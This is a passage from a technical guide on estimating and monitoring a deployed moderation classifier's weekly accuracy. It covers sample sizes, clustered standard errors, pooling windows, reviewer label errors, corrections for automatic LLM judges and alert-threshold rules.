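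All these figures assume that the reviewers' labels are correct and that the team checks the data only once. Label errors and weekly checks both require further corrections. If the sample is stratified or otherwise weighted, K does not follow a binomial distribution, so the team needs to use the weighted standard error instead.

### How many labels are enough

To get an interval of â ± d, the team solves d = z√(a(1 − a)/n) for n:

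n = z² a(1 − a) / d².

At 94% accuracy, 400 labels give an interval of about ±2.3 points. An interval of ±1 point needs 3.84 × 0.0564 / 0.0001, or about 2,170 labels, which is more than five weeks' supply. Halving the width takes four times as many labels. The stratified design described earlier would need only about 800 labels for ±1 point, if the team's guesses about each stratum are right. Planning for the lowest accuracy that matters is safer, because the same 400 labels give a wider interval, ±2.9 points, at 90% accuracy.

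A margin in percentage points is a poor target for a very accurate model. If the error rate is 0.5%, an interval of ±1 point can't distinguish a nearly perfect model from one with a 1.5% error rate. *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events* (2021) argues for setting the margin relative to the size of the rate. A team would need about 19,000 labels to estimate a 0.5% error rate to within a fifth of its value, compared with 1,500 for a 6% error rate.

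The width of an interval does not directly tell the team how likely it is to notice a given fall. For that, NIST's *Sample sizes required* gives a formula based on the current error rate p₀, the error rate p₁ that the team wants to detect, and the difference δ between them:

n = ( (z_α √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z_β √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / δ )² + 1/δ.

With a 5% chance of a false alarm (z_α = 1.645) and a 10% chance of missing a real change (z_β = 1.282), detecting a fall from 94% to 90% takes 401 labels, almost exactly the weekly budget. Detecting a fall to 92% takes about 1,410 labels, and a fall to 93% about 5,250, or 13 weeks' worth. One weekly sample is therefore large enough to detect a fall to the 90% floor, but too small to detect these smaller falls as reliably.

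### When 400 labels are worth fewer

The binomial formula assumes independent results, but related posts can violate this assumption. One user may write fifty similar comments, thousands of accounts may copy one spam message, and a news event can set off a burst of near-identical arguments. The classifier tends to get all the posts in such a group right or all of them wrong, so the second label from a group adds less information than the first.

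The effect depends on how the team draws its sample and what it wants to know. If it draws posts one by one at random, the binomial standard error is still right for the classifier's accuracy on that week's traffic, copies included, but too small for predicting its accuracy in other weeks. If a spam campaign supplies 5% of posts, the sample will contain about 20 copies. If the classifier misses them all, the week's accuracy falls by five points, but those errors have a single cause, which may disappear when the campaign ends.

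Drawing posts in groups makes even the estimate for the current week less precise. A team might do this because reviewers work faster when they read several posts by the same user. Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect, the variance under the actual design divided by the variance under simple random sampling. *Old and new cluster designs in emergency field surveys* gives it as

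DEFF = 1 + ρ(m − 1),

where m is the number of labels per group and ρ, the intraclass correlation, runs from 0 for unrelated results within a group to 1 for identical ones. The effective sample size is n/DEFF.

If the 400 labels come from 80 users with five posts each and ρ is 0.2, the design effect is 1.8. The sample is then equivalent to 222 independent labels, and the margin grows from ±2.3 to ±3.1 points. *A note on Wilson coverage intervals for proportions estimated from complex samples* shows how to account for this in the Wilson interval by replacing n with the effective sample size. If 94% of the sampled predictions are correct, the interval runs from 90.1% to 96.4%, just above the 90% floor. Taking two posts from each of 200 users would reduce the design effect to 1.2.

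A few very active users increase the design effect further. *The ThRombolysis in UnconTrolled Hypertension (TRUTH) protocol*, the plan for a clinical study across hospitals, uses the formula 1 + ρ((cv² + 1)m − 1) for groups of unequal size, where cv is the standard deviation of group size divided by its mean. If cv is 1 in the example, the design effect is 2.8 and the 400 labels give only as much information as 143 independent ones.

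The value of ρ is the weak point of these calculations. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* puts most values between 0.00 and 0.20, but student groups are a doubtful guide to spam. A team can avoid guessing by estimating the standard error from its own labels. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends the clustered standard error for this:

SE_clustered = √( SE² + (1/n²) Σ (c_i − â)(c_j − â) ),

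where the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different items from the same group. If the results within groups tend to agree, these products are positive on average and the standard error grows.

Miller compared clustered and simple standard errors on three language-model benchmarks. The clustered standard error was 1.10 times the simple one on one set of reading questions, 1.88 times on a set of mathematics problems translated into several languages, and 3.05 times on another set of reading questions, many of which share a passage. The last ratio corresponds to a design effect of about nine. *EU-Agent-Bench* (2025), a test of whether AI agents break EU law, also uses clustered standard errors because its 600 requests are variations on 60 originals.

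The correction is reliable only with a fairly large number of groups. In simulations with few questions, Bowyer and colleagues found that clustered intervals also contained the true value too rarely, and only intervals from a Bayesian model of the groups contained it as often as intended. If half of a week's errors come from one campaign, the team should report accuracy with and without that campaign.

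### How many weeks to pool

Pooling several weeks of labels reduces the noise, but older labels describe older traffic. If accuracy falls by d points a week, the average over the last k weeks is too high by d(k − 1)/2 points. Suppose true accuracy over four weeks is 94%, 93%, 92% and 91%:

| Weeks pooled | Expected estimate | Overstatement | Standard error | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
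| 1 | 91.0% | 0 points | 1.43 points | 1.43 points |
| 2 | 91.5% | 0.5 | 0.99 | 1.11 |
| 3 | 92.0% | 1.0 | 0.78 | 1.27 |
| 4 | 92.5% | 1.5 | 0.66 | 1.64 |

The last column is the square root of the sum of the squared overstatement and the squared standard error. Pooling four weeks roughly halves the standard error but overstates current accuracy by 1.5 points, so it is worse overall than using the latest week alone. The pooled figure also looks more trustworthy than it is, because its typical 95% interval, 91.2% to 93.8%, is narrow but excludes the current accuracy of 91%. In their work on active testing, Zhu and colleagues warn about this combination of low variance and lasting bias.

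The best window is the number of weeks k for which k²(k − 1) is close to 2σ²/d², where σ is the standard error of a single week's estimate and d is the weekly decline in accuracy. That gives two weeks for a decline of one point a week, and four or five for a decline of 0.2 points. Han, Huang and Wang (2024), in *Model Assessment and Selection under Temporal Distribution Shift*, find the same scaling for drift of bounded speed. The best window is proportional to d^(−2/3), so if drift is eight times faster, the best window is a quarter as long.

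A team rarely knows d in advance, so Han and colleagues propose choosing the window from the data. For each candidate window, their method computes a margin for sampling noise. It compares the window's average with that of every shorter window and counts any gap larger than the two margins combined as bias. The method chooses the window with the smallest sum of noise and bias. Han and colleagues prove that its error is close to that of the best window, up to a logarithmic factor.

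They tested the method by using it to choose among competing models. The weekly share of deep-learning papers among machine-learning preprints drifted slowly, and a fixed 64-week window had about a quarter of the error of a one-week window. Apartment prices in Dubai changed more abruptly, and windows of 1 to 16 months did clearly better than longer ones. The adaptive method came close to the best fixed window on the apartments but had about 40% more error than the best fixed window on the preprints.

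With 400 labels a week, the method would not help the moderation team much. At the confidence setting used in these experiments, it would detect bias only if last week's accuracy differed from the four-week average by about five points or more. The gap in the example above is 1.5 points, so the method would keep pooling.

### Exponential weights and Bayesian updating

Exponential weighting avoids a sharp cut-off. Each week the team computes

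new estimate = α × this week's accuracy + (1 − α) × previous estimate.

With α = 2/(k + 1), this has the same standard error as a k-week window when accuracy is stable, and the same lag once a steady decline has gone on for long enough. For four weeks, α is 0.4. The two differ after a sudden change. If accuracy drops overnight from 94% to 88%, these are the expected estimates:

| Full weeks since the drop | Latest week only | Four-week window | Exponential, α = 0.4 |
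|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88.0% | 92.5% | 91.6% |
| 2 | 88.0% | 91.0% | 90.2% |
| 3 | 88.0% | 89.5% | 89.3% |
| 4 | 88.0% | 88.0% | 88.8% |

After accuracy changes, an exponentially weighted estimate moves towards the new level faster at first, but results from before the change always keep some weight. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) describes the same trade-off for detectors that compare windows, where long windows can miss rapid drift and short ones can miss gradual change.

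A Bayesian update starts with a probability distribution over possible accuracies and revises it as labels arrive. Bowyer and colleagues start from a uniform distribution, which a labelled sample turns into a Beta distribution with parameters 1 + (number right) and 1 + (number wrong). For 376 right out of 400, this is Beta(377, 25). Its mean is 93.8% and its central 95% range is 91.2% to 95.9%, the same as the Wilson interval to one decimal place. Unlike a confidence interval, the distribution also gives the probability that accuracy is below a chosen level. Given the uniform starting point, the probability that it is below 90% is about 0.3%.

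The simple version assumes that accuracy never changes, so after 26 weeks at 94%, one week at 88% lowers the mean only to 93.8%. Shrinking the counts of correct and incorrect predictions before adding each new week's results fixes this. Multiplying both counts by 0.6 gives almost the same estimates as exponential weighting with α = 0.4, and also provides a range. In the long run the counts add up to about 1,000 labels, which gives a range of about ±1.5 points, compared with ±1.2 for sampling noise alone. The extra width allows for a little drift, but the range is too narrow to cover both the noise and a 1.5-point lag.

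The simplest workable option for the moderation team is to plot the latest week's accuracy, with its Wilson interval, next to the four-week average. The weekly figure shows a sudden drop without delay. If the weekly figure stays below the average for several weeks in a row, accuracy is probably declining and the average is too high an estimate of current accuracy.

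## Correcting for label errors and using automatic judges

The calculations so far have treated every human label as correct. Reviewers make mistakes, and when accuracy is high, most of these make the classifier look worse than it is. Suppose reviewers give the wrong answer on a random share e of posts. They agree with the classifier when both are right or both are wrong, so measured accuracy is

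a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e = a − e(2a − 1).

| Reviewer error rate | Measured accuracy if the true figure is 94% | If it is 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 94.0% | 90.0% |
| 2% | 92.2% | 88.4% |
| 5% | 89.6% | 86.0% |

If 5% of the labels are wrong, a classifier as accurate as it was at release appears to be below the 90% floor. A team can allow for a constant label error rate, but a change in the rate looks like drift. If a new group of reviewers raises it from 2% to 5%, measured accuracy falls by 2.6 points even though the classifier and the traffic haven't changed.

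Reviewer mistakes distort recall even more, because harmless posts far outnumber violations. Suppose reviewers wrongly mark 2% of harmless posts as violations and make no other mistakes. That would add 1,710 apparent missed violations to the 1,500 real ones in the day's traffic at release. Measured accuracy would be 92.4%, but measured recall would be 73% instead of the true 85%.

Labelling mistakes can also make the classifier seem more accurate than it is. If reviewers see the classifier's decision first and accept half of its errors as correct, a true accuracy of 88% will be measured as 94%.

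A change in labelling guidelines can suddenly lower measured accuracy. Suppose borderline insults make up 3% of posts, the classifier leaves them all up, and reviewers have always marked that as right. If new guidelines call these posts violations, measured accuracy drops from 94% to 91% in the week they take effect. The team can check whether the guidelines are responsible by relabelling an earlier week's sample under the new wording. If accuracy on those old posts also falls by three points, the traffic has not changed. Relabelling the same 400 posts measures the effect with a standard error of 0.85 points, while comparing two separate weekly samples gives 1.86.

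To interpret the fall, the team still has to decide whether the new wording reflects a real change of policy or a drafting mistake. If the policy has changed, the classifier is now wrong about those posts. If the wording is a mistake, only the guidelines need fixing.

### Double labelling, adjudication and control items

In double labelling, two reviewers judge the same post without seeing each other's answer. If each is wrong 5% of the time, independently, they disagree on 2e(1 − e) = 9.5% of posts, or 38 out of 400. The team can work backwards from the disagreement rate D to the error rate:

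e = (1 − √(1 − 2D)) / 2.

In adjudication, another reviewer, usually a more experienced one, settles the disagreements. Even if the adjudicator is also wrong 5% of the time, the share of wrong labels falls from 5% to 0.7%, and measured accuracy rises from 89.6% to 93.4%. But the procedure takes 838 reviews for 400 posts. With only 400 reviews a week, the team could cover about 190 posts, and the standard error would rise to about 1.8 points.

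Sending the adjudicator only the posts on which the reviewer and the classifier disagree would take less work. There would be about 42 of these a week, of which 19 are reviewer mistakes. This misses the rarer cases where both make the same mistake, so the accuracy estimate is slightly too high, by about 0.35 percentage points at a true accuracy of 94% and 0.75 points at 90%. The adjudicator should also get some undisputed posts, without knowing which posts were disputed.

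Neither method catches a mistake that all the reviewers share, such as misreading the same slang. To catch those mistakes, the team needs to mix control items into the normal queue without identifying them. These are a fixed set of posts whose answers specialists have settled in advance. Since the posts and answers stay the same, a change in the results points to the reviewers or their instructions. With 40 control items a week, a rise in the error rate from 2% to 5% increases the average number of mistakes from 0.8 to 2 a week, so it takes a couple of months of results to detect. The team also has to replace part of the set regularly, because reviewers come to recognise old items and the set contains no new slang.

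Some posts have no settled answer. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (Merad, Martinon and Raki, 2026), which describes a software library for combining human labels with automatic ones, lists as open problems both disagreement between experts and experts who give different answers at different times.

### Correcting a judge with known error rates

An automatic judge, often a large language model, can mark far more predictions than reviewers can. Two rates describe its mistakes. Sensitivity, q₁, is the share of right decisions that it marks as right. Specificity, q₀, is the share of wrong decisions that it marks as wrong. The share of all decisions that it marks as right is therefore

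p = a q₁ + (1 − a)(1 − q₀).

Solving for a gives the Rogan-Gladen correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for disease screening:

â = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₁ + q₀ − 1).

The denominator is Youden's J, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that the correction assumes the judge is better than random guessing, which means J is positive.

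Suppose the moderation team's judge has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 70%, so J is 0.65. At a true accuracy of 94%, it marks 0.94 × 0.95 + 0.06 × 0.30 = 91.1% of decisions as right, and the correction gives (0.911 − 0.30)/0.65 = 94%. If accuracy falls to 90%, the raw score falls only to 88.5%, so a four-point drop in accuracy appears as a 2.6-point drop. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) explain in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that an imperfect judge's raw score is too low when accuracy is high and too high when accuracy is low. For this judge, the raw score equals the true accuracy at 85.7%.

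The team has to estimate the two rates from human labels, and their uncertainty carries over into the result. With m₁ right and m₀ wrong decisions among the human-labelled predictions, and N predictions marked by the judge alone, the variance is approximately

[ p(1 − p)/N + a² q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁ + (1 − a)² q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ ] / J².

A weekly sample of 400 labels contains about 376 right decisions and 24 wrong ones. With a sample this size, the judge-based estimate has a standard error of 1.84 points after correction, even if the judge marks an unlimited number of posts. The 400 labels alone give a standard error of 1.19 points, so using the judge makes the estimate less precise. By Lee and colleagues' formula, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity would need both to be about 95% to give a more precise estimate than human labels alone at this accuracy.

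The method is more attractive if the team measures the judge's rates once and reuses them. Ten weeks of labels would reduce the standard error to 0.58 points. Lee and colleagues show that the correction remains valid when accuracy changes, as long as the judge's two rates stay the same. For example, if accuracy falls to 88%, this judge marks 87.2% of decisions as right, and the formula correctly converts that to 88%.

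New traffic can easily change those rates. Suppose accuracy falls from 94% to 88% because of slang that the judge also misreads, so that its specificity drops from 70% to 40%. The judge now marks 90.8% of decisions as right, and correcting with the old rates gives 93.5%, so a six-point fall looks like half a point. Conversely, if accuracy stays at 94% but sensitivity slips from 95% to 92%, the corrected figure is 89.7%, which would raise a false alarm. Dividing by J enlarges these errors, and does so most for weak judges because their J is smallest.

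*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a severe case from a comparison of two language models on biology questions. One model was 4.8 points more accurate than the other, but correcting both scores with a single set of judge error rates put it 33 points behind, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points behind. The judge's J was 0.09 on one model's answers and 0.38 on the other's. This difference is a reason for the moderation team to measure the judge's error rates again after releasing a new classifier.

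### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, or PPI, uses a fresh human sample to correct the judge's average error directly, without estimating sensitivity or specificity. Suppose that in one week:

1. The judge marks a large random sample of N predictions and finds 91.1% right.
2. Reviewers label a separate random sample of n = 400 and find 370 right, or 92.5%.
3. The judge marks the same 400 and finds 360 right, or 90.0%. On average, its marks are 2.5 points too low.
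4. The team adds this difference to the judge's score on the large sample, which gives 93.6%.

With g for the judge's mark and c for the human result (1 if right, 0 if wrong), the estimator is

â_PPI = (1/N) Σ g_j + (1/n) Σ (c_i − g_i),

where the first sum runs over the large sample and the second over the human-labelled one. Its variance is Var(g)/N + Var(c − g)/n. The estimate is right on average however bad the judge is, because the correction cancels whatever average error the judge makes. A bad judge does make the estimate noisier, since c − g then varies more.

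The tuned version, PPI++, adds a weight λ that controls how much the judge counts:

â_PPI++ = (1/n) Σ c_i + λ [ (1/N) Σ g_j − (1/n) Σ g_i ].

With λ = 0 this is the plain human average, and with λ = 1 it is PPI. The best weight is

λ = Cov(c, g) / ( (1 + n/N) Var(g) ),

which is about 0.45 for the moderation team's judge. This number has a simple meaning when N is large. A decision that the judge marks as right is in fact right 98% of the time, and one that it marks as wrong is right 53% of the time. The weight is the difference between the two. In the example, the judge's score on the labelled sample is 1.1 points lower than on the week's traffic, which suggests that the sample is slightly harder than average. PPI++ therefore moves the human estimate up by 0.45 × 1.1 points, from 92.5% to 93.0%.

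With unlimited judged cases, the variance at the best weight is

(1 − ρ²) × a(1 − a)/n,

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's marks and true correctness. For this judge, ρ is 0.54. These are the standard errors with 400 human labels at 94% accuracy:

| Method | Standard error |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 1.19 points |
| Rogan-Gladen, rates from the same 400 labels | 1.84 |
| PPI | 1.27 |
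| PPI++ | 1.00 |

Only PPI++ improves on the human labels alone. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that in general, for large samples and an imperfect judge that is better than guessing, tuned PPI++ has a smaller variance than PPI, which has a smaller variance than Rogan-Gladen. It also shows that for right-or-wrong marks, no standard estimator can do better than PPI++ in large samples.

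### How many labels a judge saves

The share of labels saved is ρ², which depends on how well the judge separates right decisions from wrong ones. Agreement with reviewers is a poor guide to this, as the following judges show for a classifier that is 94% accurate:

| Sensitivity | Specificity | Agreement with reviewers | Correlation | Labels saved | Labels needed to match 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
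| 95% | 23% | 91% | 0.18 | 3% | 387 |
| 95% | 70% | 94% | 0.54 | 29% | 282 |
| 99% | 79% | 98% | 0.80 | 64% | 144 |

A judge that marked every decision as right would agree with reviewers 94% of the time and save nothing.

The judge can mark just a sample of the 700,000 predictions. If the judge with a correlation of 0.54 marks 4,000, we need about 290 human labels, nearly as few as if it marked every prediction. Using the judge this way saves money if one judge call costs less than about 1/36 as much as a human label.

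The formula also assumes that the team knows the best λ, but the team has to estimate it from the same scarce labels. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that, for normally distributed data, the correlation must be above 1/√(n − 2) for PPI++ to improve on human labels alone. This limit is 0.05 with 400 labels but 0.24 with 20, so a judge may improve the estimate of overall accuracy but worsen the estimate for a small slice. These limits are only a rough guide, because right-or-wrong results don't follow a normal distribution and a weekly sample contains only about 24 errors from which to learn the correlation.

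Mani and colleagues also found that the standard intervals can be too narrow, because the same labels are used to choose the weight and measure the error. In one experiment with 20 labels and a correlation of 0.81, the intervals contained the true value only 87% of the time. Cross-fitting avoids this by choosing the weight on one half of the labels, applying it to the other half, then swapping the halves and averaging the two estimates. Merad and colleagues recommend at least 50 human labels per batch or stratum for the standard intervals, and resampling methods when there are fewer.

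### How well judges have performed

Published results on how much automatic judges help vary widely. In the most favourable case here, Merad and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge whether an AI assistant's behaviour was risky in 568 conversations. It marked 65.5% as risky, while human experts marked 52.5%, so its raw score was 13 percentage points too high. But its correlation with the experts was 0.59, and combining its judgements with 100 human labels gave an estimate as precise as 143 to 157 human labels alone would give, depending on the sampling design. Stratifying by subject area helped most.

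Chen and colleagues tested two weaker judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2, on about 400 to 500 human votes for each of three pairs of chatbots. The judges' J values were between 0.14 and 0.46. With a tenth of the votes used as human labels, 90% intervals from PPI++ were 27 to 30 points wide, compared with 76 to 96 for Rogan-Gladen. The judges' raw scores were so biased that, in three of the six combinations of judge and chatbot pair, intervals based on those scores alone never contained the true win rate. Chen and colleagues do not report results for human labels alone, but 41 to 49 votes would give a simple interval 24 to 26 points wide, so these judges appear to have added nothing.

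Lee and colleagues tried Rogan-Gladen with seven judges on similar chatbot votes, and none gave a lower variance than human labels alone. Stronger judges such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. On AlpacaEval, another benchmark, even the small GPT-4.1-mini gave a lower variance than human labels alone.

The broadest comparison is in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026), where eight models judged one another's answers, giving 56 pairs of judge and judged model on each of two benchmarks. On MMLU-Pro, a set of text questions, a Rogan-Gladen correction would save human labels for only six pairs, the best of which would save 31%. On MMMU-Pro, which includes images, it would save none. Claude Sonnet 5 gave the right verdict on 84% of GPT-5.5's answers, but correcting its marks would take four times as many labels as checking the answers directly. GPT-5.5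 was right on about 81% of the questions, so a judge that approved everything would have scored almost as well. These label estimates are all optimistic, because they leave out the work of finding enough wrong answers to measure the judge's specificity.

Choi and colleagues did not test PPI++, which could have saved labels where Rogan-Gladen did not. Their results are still a good reason for the moderation team to measure its own judge before relying on it. The team needs no new labels for this. It can run the judge on posts that reviewers have already labelled and compute the correlation between the judge's outputs and the reviewers' labels.

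*Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to measure a judge's reliability with fewer labels. The method draws 20 random sets of items, picks the one on which the judge agrees with other models about as well as it does on the whole collection, and sends that set to human reviewers. Across 15 datasets, this needed about a third fewer labels than random selection. But the chosen items are not a random sample, so the monitoring team should not reuse them to estimate the network's accuracy.

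A judge's quality can also differ between parts of the traffic. Xu and Sun (2026), in *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?*, construct a case in which predictions are informative on every part of the data, but correlate positively with the truth on one part and negatively on another. The overall correlation is zero, so PPI++ gains nothing. Their method learns where the predictions help and uses them only there. A moderation team could more simply set a separate λ for each major language.

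### New judges, shared mistakes and stale labels

A provider can update the language model used as the judge without the team noticing. Suppose an update raises the judge's sensitivity from 95% to 98%. The judge now marks 93.9% of decisions as right, while accuracy is still 94%. If the team applies the old correction of 2.9 points, it will report 96.8%, which is 2.8 points too high even though the judge has improved. The team should keep the judge's version and prompt fixed where it can, and log both. After any change, it should run the new judge on the stored human-labelled posts, as Fiedler describes, which requires no new labels. It should not tune the judge's prompt on the labels it uses for the correction, because the judge will then seem more accurate on those posts than it is on the rest of the traffic.

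A judge may make the same mistakes as the classifier, especially if the two learned from similar data. Language models used as judges also have biases, and Unell and colleagues list preferences for longer answers, for answers in a certain position and for the judge's own output. In the slang example, where accuracy falls to 88% and the judge's specificity to 40%, Rogan-Gladen with the old rates gave 93.5%. PPI with fresh human labels would give 88% on average, because reviewers see the mistakes that the judge misses. The judge becomes less useful, with a correlation of 0.39 and a saving of 15%, but it does not bias the result.

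PPI loses this protection if the human labels are old. Suppose accuracy falls from 94% to 88% while the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. With human labels from before the fall, PPI gives 90.1% and PPI++ gives 92.2%, both above the floor. PPI++ is further off because its tuning gives more weight to the outdated human average. Merad and colleagues say that the most common violation of the method's assumptions in practice is using labels older than the traffic.

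The team therefore has to keep collecting human labels for as long as it relies on the judge. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this for rankings of language models. It shows that if the judge is imperfect, inference stops being valid when random human sampling shrinks to zero. The human labels also have to be accurate, because PPI corrects the judge towards the reviewers. If reviewers are wrong on 5% of posts, PPI's estimate for a classifier that is 94% accurate will converge to 89.6%, however many posts the judge marks.

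The moderation team could use its judge to cut the weekly sample from 400 labels to 282, or keep all 400 and get a more precise estimate. Keeping all 400 is safer because, if slang lowers both accuracy and the judge's specificity as in the example, the standard error would be about 1.5 points with 400 labels and 1.8 with 282.

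## Setting the alert threshold

The team now has an accuracy estimate each week and needs a limit to compare it with. That limit can be absolute, such as 90%, or relative, such as four percentage points below the accuracy at release. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, treat the two as separate statistical tests.

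### Absolute and relative limits

An absolute limit protects users directly, because 10,000 wrong decisions a day do the same damage whatever the model scored before. A relative limit better shows that something has changed, but a series of slightly worse models can lower it. If two successive retrained models start at 92% and 90%, a four-point tolerance allows accuracy to fall to 88% and then to 86%. *Information and reference requirements for auditing collider classifiers* (2026), on models used in particle physics, defines a relative claim by both the tolerated drop and a named reference deployment. Keeping the original release as the reference would stop the limit from falling.

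The accuracy at release is also only an estimate. Suppose the 94% comes from 1,000 held-back posts, which gives it a standard error of 0.75 points. If the true figure was 92.5%, a real fall of 2.5 points is enough to reach the limit. Labelling more posts each week does not reduce the error in the release figure.

The team can allow for this by using the standard error of the difference,

√( a₀(1 − a₀)/n₀ + a_t(1 − a_t)/n ),

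where n₀ is the number of labels behind the release figure and n the number behind the current one. With 1,000 labels at release and 400 now, this is 1.68 points when current accuracy is 90%, compared with 1.50 if the release figure were exact. To be 95% confident that accuracy has fallen by more than four points, the team needs to see a fall of 6.8 points in the estimates. With only 400 labels at release, it needs to see 7.1.

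Podkopaev and Ramdas's stricter method raises an alert only when a lower bound on the current error rate exceeds an upper bound on the release error rate plus the tolerance. In their simulation, which used a less accurate model, the upper bound was about 2.5 points above the estimated release error rate with 1,000 held-back examples.

Accuracy over the first four weeks of live traffic would be a better baseline than the release score. It would rest on 1,600 labels, with a standard error of 0.59 points, and the same reviewers would produce the later labels. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2006) notes in its guide to assessing data that measurement bias is a great concern in comparisons with a fixed standard, but usually cancels out between two populations. With the constant 2% reviewer error rate considered earlier, a fall from 94% to 90% still appears as 3.8 points, but both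 measured figures are too low to compare fairly with a fixed floor.

### Where the limit comes from

The most direct way to derive a limit is from the harm errors do. Suppose the platform counts a missed violation as five times as harmful as a wrongly flagged post. The 1,500 missed violations and 4,500 wrong flags at release add up to 12,000 units of harm a day, an average of two units per error. If the platform can accept 20,000 units a day, it can accept 10,000 errors at that average, which gives the floor of 90%.

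This calculation holds only while the mix of errors stays the same. In the earlier example with 3,300 missed violations and 2,700 wrong flags, the harm is 19,200 units, almost at the limit, although accuracy is still 94%. The team therefore needs a separate limit for recall.

The threshold can also depend on the accuracy of whatever would replace the classifier. If an earlier version is right on 91% of current posts, a threshold of 90% is too low, because users would be better off with the old version as soon as the new one drops below 91%. If the only fallback is a keyword filter with 80% accuracy, accuracy below 90% is a reason to repair the classifier but not to switch it off.

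The team should test the fallback on the same labelled posts, since drift affects it too. Using the same posts also makes the comparison more precise. If one system is right and the other wrong on 5% of posts, the standard error of the difference is about 1.1 points with a shared sample of 400, compared with about 2.1 with separate samples of 400.

Factories often use control charts, which set limits based on past variation. A typical limit is three standard deviations from the mean, and the standards body ASTM puts the risk of crossing it by chance at 0.135% on one side. For a model with 94% accuracy, the lower limit would be 90.4% with 400 labels and 92.9% with 4,000, although a fall to 92.9% would do no more harm with the larger sample than with the smaller one. EPA gives a similar example of a plant whose waste water should have a pH of 5.9. After several years of data, the average is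 5.8996, and the difference is statistically significant but barely measurable.

*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), an audit of decision models, also bases its margin on measurement, using two points because that is about the smallest difference that 2,000 test items can show. It recommends a smaller margin where a wrong action is much worse than a review. A team can use past variation and sample size to check whether a limit is practical, but it is better to choose the limit by considering harm and the available alternatives. The team should set the limit before it sees the data, or it may move the limit to suit the result.

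### Three rules for one check

The 90% floor applies to true accuracy, which the team never observes. It has to choose separately which estimate will raise an alert. Three common rules use the same floor but put the alert threshold in different places. With one-sided 95% Wilson limits and 400 labels, they work as follows:

- **Lower confidence limit below 90%:** alert if 369 or fewer predictions are right (an estimate below 92.5%).
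- **Point estimate below 90%:** alert if 359 or fewer are right.
- **Upper confidence limit below 90%:** alert if 350 or fewer are right (87.5% or less).

The binomial distribution gives the chance of an alert from a single check:

| True accuracy | Lower limit below 90% | Point estimate below 90% | Upper limit below 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 94% | 8.9% | 0.07% | under 0.01% |
| 92% | 60% | 6.2% | 0.1% |
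| 90% | 95% | 46% | 6.0% |
| 88% | 99.8% | 88% | 40% |
| 86% | over 99.9% | 99% | 83% |

If the classifier is still as accurate as it was at release, the lower-limit rule raises a false alarm in about one week in eleven, and the other two rules almost never do. If accuracy has dropped to 88%, the upper-limit rule misses the fall in 60% of weeks, the point-estimate rule in 12% and the lower-limit rule in 0.2%. The lower-limit rule also raises an alert in more than half of weeks when accuracy is 92%, which is just above the floor and which the team considers acceptable.

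The upper-limit rule guards against false alarms. The team presumes that the classifier is good enough until the data show otherwise, so when the data are inconclusive, users risk relying on a classifier that isn't. JCGM (2012), an international committee that writes guides on measurement, calls this guarded rejection and illustrates it with speeding tickets. If the limit is 100 km/h and the radar has a standard uncertainty of 2%, police who want to be 99.9% sure that a driver was speeding should issue a ticket only when the radar reads 107 km/h or more.

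The lower-limit rule guards against missing a fall in accuracy. The team presumes that accuracy is too low until a sample shows otherwise, so an inconclusive sample means extra checks and repairs for the operator. EPA calls this "proof of safety", as opposed to "proof of hazard", and environmental regulators use both. Surveyors of a closed nuclear site have to show that radioactivity is below the limit, while people testing waste water start by assuming that it is not toxic.

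Comparing the point estimate with the floor, which JCGM calls "shared risk", favours neither side. When the estimate is very close to the floor, either decision can have up to a 50% chance of being wrong. *Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2023), a guide from the British accreditation body UKAS, explains why this comparison alone is not a valid decision rule. JCGM describes a common extra condition for measuring instruments, that twice the standard uncertainty be no more than a third of the permitted error. For a tolerance of four points, that would require about 2,000 labels.

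Dolin and colleagues, Podkopaev and Ramdas, and the software library of Merad and colleagues all require evidence of harm before an alert. *Suitability Filter* (Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues, 2025) instead requires evidence that the model is still accurate enough. It estimates accuracy from the model's outputs without new labels, and rates the model "suitable" only if the data show that accuracy has not dropped by more than the margin. Otherwise the result is "inconclusive". The upper-limit rule also alerts only on evidence of harm, so a week without an alert is not evidence that accuracy is above 90%.

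In a companion guide on planning data collection, EPA (2006) advises choosing the presumption according to which error is worse near the limit. The planners also define a "gray region" on one side of the limit, where they tolerate frequent mistakes, and set an error rate at each end. With the upper-limit rule, the team would have to tolerate frequent misses down to 85.4%, where the chance of a miss drops to 10%. Raising that point to 88% would take about 2,120 labels. With the lower-limit rule, the gray region lies between 90% and 94%, which is exactly the margin the team has. Its 400 labels are therefore enough for the lower-limit rule but too few for the upper-limit rule.

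The best threshold also depends on how much harm a false alarm does compared with a missed decline. For this reason, *Agent Delivery Engineering Predictive Reliability Framework* (2026) recommends no universal threshold. It tested four alert thresholds on past data from AI agents. The most sensitive one caught 47.5% of the declines, and 42% of its alerts were false.

### Warning, action and recovery levels

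A false alarm in one week out of eleven is expensive if each alert starts a full investigation, but cheap if it only leads to more labels. The team can therefore use the lower-limit rule as a warning. In quality control, as iSixSigma describes it, the standard response to crossing a warning limit is to take another sample, and to act if that one crosses the limit too. For the moderation team, the scheme could work like this:

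1. If fewer than 370 of the 400 predictions are right, the team draws another 400 from the same week's traffic.
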